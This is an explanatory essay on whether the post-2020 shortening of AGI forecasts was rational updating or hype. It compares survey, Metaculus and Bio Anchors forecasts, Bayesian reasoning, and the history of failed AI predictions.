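# Whether the shortening of AGI timelines after 2020 was rational updating or a hype cycle

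## How AGI forecasts changed between 2016 and 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. No agreed test exists, and forecasters use different definitions, some much harder to satisfy than others. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline. In 2020 most published timelines put AGI around the middle of the century or later. By 2026 most had moved to the 2030s and 2040s and a few to the late 2020s, although one large panel of experts still gave 2050.

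There are three competing explanations for why AGI forecasts moved earlier after 2020. The first is that AI systems did things careful forecasters had not expected, which justified earlier dates. The second is that the old dates were already too late given the evidence available at the time, so the change was an overdue correction. The third is that vivid products, money and publicity changed opinion more than evidence did.

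Writers disagree about whether the shorter timelines were rational updating or hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) had all underestimated it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that many people who revised their dates in November 2026 were only making a change they should have made earlier. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, described one influential scenario of early AGI as "practically marketing materials" for AI companies.

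### The forecasters and their definitions

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group where Katja Grace has led four surveys of researchers who published at leading AI venues, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace explained in *FAQ* (2025) that her team kept the questions almost identical, which makes the rounds comparable in a way that few other forecasts are. The surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider whether this was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results. The December 2024 results came out only in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian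 business publication Portfolio, gives the forecast dates from that round alongside the earlier ones.

Müller and Bostrom (2025) set a lower bar in an older survey, asking four groups of experts about machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, is a reposting of work from 2012 and 2013.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and update probabilities, hosts a weaker and a stricter AGI question. The stricter question has four conditions, including general robotic ability, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* tracks its forecasts from 2020 to February 2026. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, compared the computation available for training with estimates, based on brains and evolution, of how much transformative AI would require. She defined transformative AI as software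 with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares Cotra's dates with those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which rewarded 169 forecasters for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

The organisers of that tournament now run a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

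Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, give the earliest dates. They wrote the scenario AI 2027, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented in April 2025. Most of their forecasts are for milestones on the way to AGI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as existing once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher could take over all AI research. The milestone closest to AGI in the usual sense is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

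| When | Who | Milestone | 50% date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040–2050 | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2016 | Authors at two venues | HLMI | 2061 | Portfolio |
| 2020 | Metaculus volunteers | Stricter four-part test | About 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 | Hadshar |
| 2022 | About 700 authors at two venues | HLMI | 2059 | AI Impacts |
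| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2040 | Hadshar |
| October 2022 | Metaculus volunteers | Stricter test; weaker test | 2040; 2028 | Hadshar |
| October 2022 | XPT: 32–34 superforecasters; 23–24 experts | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three further tests | 2060; 2046 | Hadshar |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | HLMI | 2047 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
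| December 2024 | 1,580 authors at six venues | HLMI | 2042 | Portfolio |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) | 2028 | Astral Codex Ten |
| February 2026 | Metaculus volunteers | Stricter four-part test | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2028; mid-2030 | AI Futures Project |
| April–May 2026 | Panel experts; superforecasters | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) | Forecasting Research Institute |
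| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | thezvi |

### What a median date leaves out

Nearly every date in the table is the median of a probability distribution, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Reporting his forecast only as "AGI in 2034" would leave out the 25% chance he gave to 2027 or earlier and the equal chance he gave to dates after 2045.

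A forecaster's median also moves later as years pass without AGI. If 2027 ends without AGI and Alexander has learned nothing else, he must spread the probability he had placed on the years up to 2027 over later years. His new median is the date by which he had previously given AGI a 62.5% chance of arriving, which is about 2039 when interpolating linearly between his figures. So a forecaster who keeps the same median date as the years pass has in effect become more confident, and needs some evidence for it.

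The 2026 panel's dates carry a condition that is easy to lose. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 at all, and 2050 is the middle of the distribution only if it does, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Multiply the two and the chance of AGI by 2050 comes to roughly 40%. The unconditional median would lie in the later 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

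A group median also hides disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, cites a 2025 round of the same panel. In that round, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

### How wording changes the answer

Grace's team asks some respondents when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation will become fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but in December 2024 they were 2042 and 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide, though definitions and phrasing may partly explain it. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may be thinking of a few jobs, such as the priesthood,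 that people will keep whatever machines can do. Respondents may also have answered carelessly, and there is some evidence of this. In 2023, researchers gave a 25% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by the early 2030s but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, which is inconsistent because AI research is one of those tasks.

Superforecasters were no more consistent. In the XPT, they gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI", defined by four tests, by 2060. A survey just afterwards asked them about cheap AI systems "fully substitutable for human labor" or an equally profound transformation, and they gave a 13% chance by 2070. Hadshar also found that about 26% of them rated AGI by 2070 at least as likely as not, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

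Panelists in 2026 estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is a forecast about their colleagues' opinions as much as about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported the result of an earlier, similar question as a plain probability. After a critic who writes as titotal objected to that reporting, the Institute restated the result in the question's own terms.

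No single forecast date deserves much trust. Changes in the answers to the same question are better evidence, because any distortion from its wording is present each time. Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast date for every task moved 17 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 66 years earlier, from 2164 to 2098. Although the second shift was much larger in years, both cut the expected wait by about half, from 37 years to 18 for tasks and from 142 to 74 for occupations.

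### Movement in both directions

Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed little at first, moving from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022. Other surveys in 2018 and 2019 gave 2068 and 2060. The date then fell to 2047 in October 2023, fourteen months after the previous round. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two rounds, on 30 November 2022. By December 2024 the date had fallen another five years, to 2042. Portfolio summarises the series as a horizon that shrank from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to researchers forecasting an earlier date.

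Grace's team widened its invitations from two venues to six in the same round that produced the jump, so some of the jump could reflect a different population. That cannot explain the further five-year shift in 2024, when the team again drew on six venues. Low response rates are a harder problem, since only 15% of those invited answered in 2023 and 10% in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may overrepresent people optimistic about their field. Grace's team hid the topic in its invitations and paid respondents to limit that bias. An opposite bias probably arises because researchers at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect AGI early, publish less and less at the venues the team samples.

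Forecasters who watched AI closely had shortened their timelines earlier. In 2020, the median forecast on the stricter Metaculus question was about 50 years away. By the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, it was 2040. Cotra's ten-year revision also dates from 2022. ChatGPT cannot have caused the Metaculus shift, whatever its effect on the opinions of researchers in general.

Some forecasts moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 while his team was writing AI 2027. In December, *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same team at the AI Futures Project, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to contribute less to AI research before that point. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report,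 said that many others had pushed their estimates back over the year as they saw how uneven AI performance was, according to a Guardian report cited in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The Metaculus median rose by two years between February 2025 and February 2026.

The direction changed again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding had progressed faster than they expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a further slight shortening in August, but its dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They are not directly comparable with the group's older dates, because a forecast that excludes any deliberate slowdown will be earlier than one that allows for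 it.

The sharpest revision came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and the group's members put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In October, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had shortened his forecast for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he spoke of five to ten years in December 2025 and now speaks of two to three. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that outlets report his earlier figures differently.

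Not everyone accepted the shorter timelines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts for 2027 imply. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% held that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought it still needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some of the disagreement over dates is disagreement over what would count as AGI.

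### How evidence revises a probability

Probability theory fixes how far a new observation should move a forecast. Write the forecaster's belief as odds, and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks next year's models have a 60% chance of passing some demanding test if AGI will arrive by 2040, and a 20% chance if it won't. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it would raise her odds to 3 to 4 and her probability to 43%. If she had thought a pass equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1, and even a spectacular result should not change her forecast.

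A failure must also count as evidence, and in this example it lowers her probability to 11%. She expects a pass with probability 28%, so if she averages 43% and 11% with weights of 28 and 72, she gets back the 20% she started with. This is the conservation of expected evidence, which means that a rational forecaster cannot expect new evidence to move her probability in one direction on average. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives an example of the less familiar case, in which a possible advance does not happen. He had seen reasonable arguments that AI might, by August 2025, complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump, and its absence was evidence against the fastest forecasts.

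### Three meanings of "rational"

The shortening of timelines could be called rational in three senses. The first is that its size fitted the evidence. For the researchers' shift from 2059 to 2047, that depends on how much more probable the AI systems of 2022 and 2023 were if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was close than if it was far away. The second is that respondents weighed those systems and did not merely absorb the mood of the year. The forecast dates alone cannot settle this, because a respondent who reasoned well and one who imitated others could give the same date. The third is that the new date will prove right, which nobody can check yet and which would not show that anyone had reasoned well.

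Whether a forecast is accurate is a separate question from whether the forecaster reasoned well. Someone who believes the old forecasts were too long can accept the dates given in 2026 as about right and still fault the forecasters for noticing only after a chatbot appeared what they could have inferred years earlier. A forecaster can also weigh every piece of evidence correctly, settle on 2035, and be wrong by decades. Todd's scoring mostly concerns how forecasts turned out, while Marcus's charge of marketing concerns how people came to hold them, so both could be correct.

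## The case that new evidence warranted the change

Before 2020, researchers disagreed about whether they could reach general abilities by enlarging existing AI methods. People who think new evidence justified the shorter timelines argue that the following years largely settled this. Companies trained larger models on more data, and the models repeatedly gained abilities that nobody had designed into them. If AGI mostly requires larger models and more data, it will probably come sooner than if it requires new ideas. On this view, each time scaling succeeded, forecasters had to move some probability from late dates to early ones.

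Alex Irpan, who works on robot learning, made this case in blog posts in August 2020 and in 2024. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at at least 95% of economically valuable work. He thought that either scaling would be enough and engineers would overcome its practical difficulties fairly soon, or scaling would run out before AGI and researchers would need a long time to find something very different. In 2015 he had guessed that progress towards AGI would come half from computation and half from better algorithms. He raised computation's share to 65% in 2020 and to about 80% in 2024.

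His dates moved less than those shares might suggest. In 2020 he gave AGI a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. In 2024 he moved the 10% date forward to 2028 and raised the chance by 2035 to 25%, but kept the 50% and 90% dates. He explained, "If scaling stops then it'll take a while." Greater confidence in scaling should also have raised his chance for 2045 a little, unless something offset it. Still, his forecast shows that someone can take the success of scaling seriously and change only the early part of the distribution.

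Irpan also checked his 2020 reasoning against what followed. He had expected that getting a next-word predictor to follow a user's intent would be very hard. Further training on examples of instructions was enough, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way outperformed one with 175 billion without it. In 2020 he had also described the most plausible path to early AGI he could think of, in which a useful app earns money, the money pays for larger training runs, and researchers converge on whatever methods scale. He judged it unlikely because so much had to go right. By 2024, he wrote, "everything I thought was unlikely came true". He had imagined the app as a huge productivity multiplier, which he admitted ChatGPT was not, but people were paying for it and investors were spending billions on hardware.

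### How Bio Anchors reached its date

Cotra's Bio Anchors report turned the scaling argument into a calculation. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), her working definition of transformative AI was software that makes economic growth ten times faster, doubling the economy every two and a half years instead of every 25.

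Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such software, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Her main method assumed a model that performs about as much computation as a human brain, and used scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the amount of data it needs, to estimate the computation required to train it. That estimate depends heavily on how long the model must work on each training example. Cotra considered lengths from seconds to years, and an example that takes hours rather than one second requires thousands of times more computation. She also considered other anchors, such as all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Since nobody knew which anchor was right, she weighted each one to get a probability distribution over the computation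 required.

Next she estimated how much computation a developer could afford. She started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, assumed that this figure would double every two and a half years, and projected how much companies would spend on their largest training runs.

Finally, she allowed for algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Tom Davidson, who later built a successor model at Open Philanthropy, writes the combination as a product:

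effective compute = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The chance that transformative AI is feasible in a given year depends on the probability that it requires no more effective compute than is available that year. Cotra also allowed a 20% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would fail without an astronomical amount of computation. She put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by about 2032, 50% by about 2050 and 60% by about 2064.

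### Rerunning the forecast with measured growth

Scott Alexander's 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compared these assumptions with later data. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. She had ignored the growing length of training runs, but this mattered less than her error on algorithms. She had assumed they would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

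Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, in which Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image classifiers. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 system, took 44 times less computation by 2019, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because researchers had been working directly on that narrow benchmark, and because a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once. She also warned, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Her assumption would have been far too low even without the reduction.

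Most of this evidence was new, since the better measurements did not exist in 2020. But a reader of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out an earlier hint from Hernandez and Brown, who had found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems.

Alexander relied on a report card by John Crox. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) put growth rates measured by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, into Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that Davidson replaced Cotra's steady growth in hardware and algorithms with growth that responds to research spending. He also let AI speed up AI research. His model forecasts when full economic automation will be possible, meaning that AI could profitably do any task people were doing in 2020, given at most a year to adapt workplaces to it.

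Alexander's review probably contains a slip in the growth rate it attributes to Cotra and Davidson. He says that effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, the product of 3.6 times more computation and algorithms 3.0 times as efficient, but he then gives 3.6 again as the total yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Crox puts Davidson's expected total at about 2.5, and the growth parameters he lists multiply to roughly 2.3, before small allowances for population and better hardware. Crox also puts measured growth at about 12 rather than 10.7, because he takes physical computation to be growing four to five times a year, but that difference hardly matters.

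Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At constant growth of 2.5 times a year, crossing it takes 30 years, which gives 2050. At 12 times a year, it takes 11 years, which gives 2031. (At 3.6, it would take about 22 years, so the slip would make the original error look much smaller than it was.) This calculation is crude, since spending cannot keep growing at the present rate for long, but it shows that a growth rate Cotra had barely researched could determine the forecast.

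Alexander also writes that Davidson's model, recalculated with Epoch's numbers, gives AGI in 2030. Crox needed a further change to reach that date:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Measured growth in computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, both measured at the efficiency of 2022 algorithms. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In tests by METR, those systems had scored about as well as human researchers who worked for four hours, but Crox conceded that his percentage was "hard to ground empirically". Davidson had estimated that going from 1% automation to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so Crox scaled up from the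 size of the 2024 systems. His headline date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035.

So measured growth brings the forecast forward by five or six years, and the rest of the ten-year shift depends on one person's estimate of how useful AI already was. The measurements have weaknesses too. Epoch's figure for algorithmic progress comes from limited data, combines different tests, and cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

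### Why Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022

Cotra revised her forecast before Epoch published the growth figures that Crox used. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

First, she lowered the bar for transformative AI. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because AI that made the field ten times faster could do the remaining ten years of work in one. Second, she no longer thought AI needed to learn new skills efficiently, because it could speed up AI research without doing so. She had expected that ability to require long training examples that take a lot of computation, and had seen little sign of this requirement shrinking. Third,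 she gave explicit weight to the possibility that training would take about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Fourth, she had projected progress in hardware and algorithms as simple trends, but now expected profitable AI products to attract more research money and AI to do some of the research itself.

Only her next two reasons were developments since 2020. The first was that deep learning had not "hit a wall" between 2020 and 2022, which counted for little because she had already given scaling an 80% chance of working. The second was that progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted, though she was unsure how much this should change her timelines. Her last reason was a correction to her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

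Some evidence pointed toward longer timelines. The 2022 Chinchilla result showed that a model of a given size should be trained on more data than she had assumed, so a brain-sized model would cost more to train. She was also surprised that companies had not found more valuable uses for language models.

Most of the revision therefore came from reconsidering the problem. A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review quoted Cotra as saying that her changes came largely from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", and suspected that social pressure had influenced both her old and new dates. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose a convenient figure, because she had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress she knew of. The commenter answered that her 2022 list, which does not include faster algorithmic progress, showed how many other parts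 of the model she could have changed.

Cotra acknowledged pressures on her forecast in both directions. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and she rarely heard anyone say that her timelines were too short. But a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to update too slowly. These pressures don't make her arguments wrong. A good argument can justify a new forecast without new evidence, but if that is what justified her revision, it isn't an example of new evidence compelling a change.

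### An account that moved both ways

If forecasters respond to evidence, some of their revisions should lengthen timelines. At the beginning of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5 came out that summer, he lowered these to 15% and 45%.

He relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50% success rate, the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Progress had sped up, but without the large jump he had thought possible. For AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, but he expected it to double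 about every 170 days. He also thought a substantial gap would remain between completing such tasks in a test and automating all of a research team's work. The faster progress in 2025 made him more confident that rapid progress would last into the 2030s, but not by enough to offset the effect of the missing jump on his forecast.

Greenblatt later wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that he had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected it to be a good deal faster, partly because AI systems useful for AI research speed up further progress. These revisions support the view that some forecasters were following evidence, because Greenblatt stated beforehand what he expected and revised his forecasts in both directions depending on whether it happened.

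### Whether the corrected forecast confirms the model

If replacing one input moves a forecast by years, the model is sensitive to that input, but it isn't necessarily right. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that Bio Anchors looked complicated but might depend on one or two numbers, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra for using single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. Alexander agrees with much of this. A wider range for algorithmic progress would have given more probability to early dates. Cotra's model gave less than 10% to dates as early as the one Alexander considers the current median in 2026.

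He also notes that Crox's date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". That match cannot confirm the model, because current opinion may be wrong and some of the people who hold it relied on similar models. Earlier forecasts based on computation varied by decades. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain in 1988 and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he revised this to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

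Events have tested some parts of Bio Anchors. Cotra assumed that AI would keep improving fairly regularly with effective compute, and so far it has, without the paradigm change that her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky thought likely. One of her anchors, which assumed that a planning horizon of seconds would be enough for AGI, has failed. AI systems can now do most tasks that take a person seconds, but they are not yet AGI.

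The date of AGI depends on how much computation it requires, which remains untested. The model also made no clear predictions about intermediate abilities that could have been used to check it. Cotra compared the difficulty of making such predictions to that of guessing how well mice would code if people had bred them for coding over millennia. Crox used evidence about abilities by estimating the requirement from what AI could do in 2024, but he had to rely on Davidson's estimate of how much further AI had to go.

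Alexander offered a simpler argument in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He said AI was on course to gain another factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in effective compute by the end of the decade, so it should improve about as much as it had in the previous three years, which would intuitively make it smarter than humans. If progress was equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or faster, he reasoned, AGI had about a two-thirds chance of arriving within five to ten years. A commenter objected that current methods might be incapable of producing AGI, or that the industry's finances might collapse, either of which could add decades. Alexander thought a collapse in investment would delay AGI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would carry on.

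His reply addresses the money but not the doubt about methods, which was Irpan's question in 2020. Measured growth in computation and algorithms cannot settle that question. Anyone who already believed in 2020 that enough computation would produce AGI had good reason by 2025 to expect it several years sooner. For someone who doubted it, the relevant evidence was what the larger models could do.

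## The case that forecasts before 2020 were too long

Some people who doubted in 2020 that larger models would lead to AGI based their doubts more on history than on the models. Leading AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had predicted human-level machines and been badly wrong. Those who see the later shift to shorter timelines as a delayed correction think forecasters gave that failure too much weight. On this view, forecasters kept their dates late while evidence for earlier ones built up, and only adjusted to that evidence after 2020.

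### The early predictions and the first AI winter

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine in 1994, give or take ten years.

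Governments lost patience and cut funding. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government stopped funding translation projects. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its AI funding at about the same time. Some histories call this the first AI winter, though they disagree about how severe it was. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson described the decade from about 1975 as boom times, because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

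For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the early predictions to find out whether AI had really been prone to repeated hype. Some of the best-known ones look weaker in context. Simon added that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in some service work. The most extreme prediction, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article that attributed it to Minsky. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

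There were also sceptics at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser thought his reasons were largely right. Muehlhauser guessed that he might have shared the optimism after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40. He admitted that he could not be sure, since he already knew how things had turned out.

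Researchers did worse in the earliest survey. In 1972, 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected AI at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it later. Most were more cautious than Simon or Minsky, but nearly 60% still gave dates that were too early, by 2022 at the latest.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs that imitated specialists on narrow tasks. Senior researchers worried openly about the excitement and introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn their colleagues. On this reading, the field as a whole had one period of exaggerated hopes for general AI. A forecaster who dismissed early dates in 2015 because AI researchers are always too optimistic was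 relying mostly on a period that had ended forty years before.

### What 95 predictions can show

A larger collection of predictions seems to show a longer record of failure. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, 62 of them by experts. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date. Experts often differed by fifty years, and as a group their predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Among experts, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 39% of non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had a similar spread.

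Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because experts judge well when they get prompt feedback, and people who predict AGI get almost none. They also tested a popular theory that researchers predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They rejected this theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Some researchers inferred from failed AI predictions that recent ones probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection effect that undermines this inference. A prediction made in 2000 that AI was ten years away could have failed by 2012, but a prediction of thirty years could not. Failed predictions should therefore include a larger share of short timelines than the full set, even if people's habits never changed.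 If the two sets look the same, people must have changed how they predict, which weakens the case that recent predictors were repeating old mistakes.

Predictions made before 2000 put AGI about as many years away as those made after, but all six made before 1980 put it closer than the overall median of 30 years. AI Impacts calculated that the chance of all six falling below the median by luck was less than 2%.

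The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group cut the 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and statements that were not about general AI. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteered predictions in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than comparable people gave in surveys.

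This record gave forecasters good reason to put little weight on public predictions. If people say "twenty years" in every decade, they are probably not responding to what happens in AI. But that pattern is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala recommended much greater uncertainty, which widens a distribution in both directions. Their data would justify a later median only as a correction for the optimism of people who make public predictions.

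### How old failures could delay a revision

Someone who thinks, because of past failures, that AI researchers tend to be overoptimistic should start with a lower probability of early AGI. But if she also discounts each new piece of evidence because earlier breakthroughs impressed people and led nowhere, she counts the same failures twice.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 9. Over several years she sees three independent results, each twice as probable if AGI is near as if it is far away. Doubling her odds three times gives 8 to 9, or 47%. If she underweights the results and treats each as only 1.2 times as probable, she reaches 16%. When a later product leads her to give those results their full weight, her forecast jumps by about 31 percentage points. An observer would attribute the jump to the product, although she had seen the evidence for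 the higher forecast years earlier.

Fear of looking foolish can have the same effect on published forecasts, because a forecaster may privately change her mind but keep giving the respectable date until others change theirs. People may also stay quiet for strategic reasons. Someone who attended a private talk in 2018 recalled that the speakers, who were close to Open Philanthropy, took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They worried that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was worth getting into but not that it was dangerous.

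Forecasters are sometimes right to discount new results. In the 1960s, researchers could write programs that solved simplified problems whether AGI was near or far, so those programs were almost no evidence about when it would arrive. Forecasters in the 2010s were wrong to discount deep learning only if its results were more informative than those early programs.

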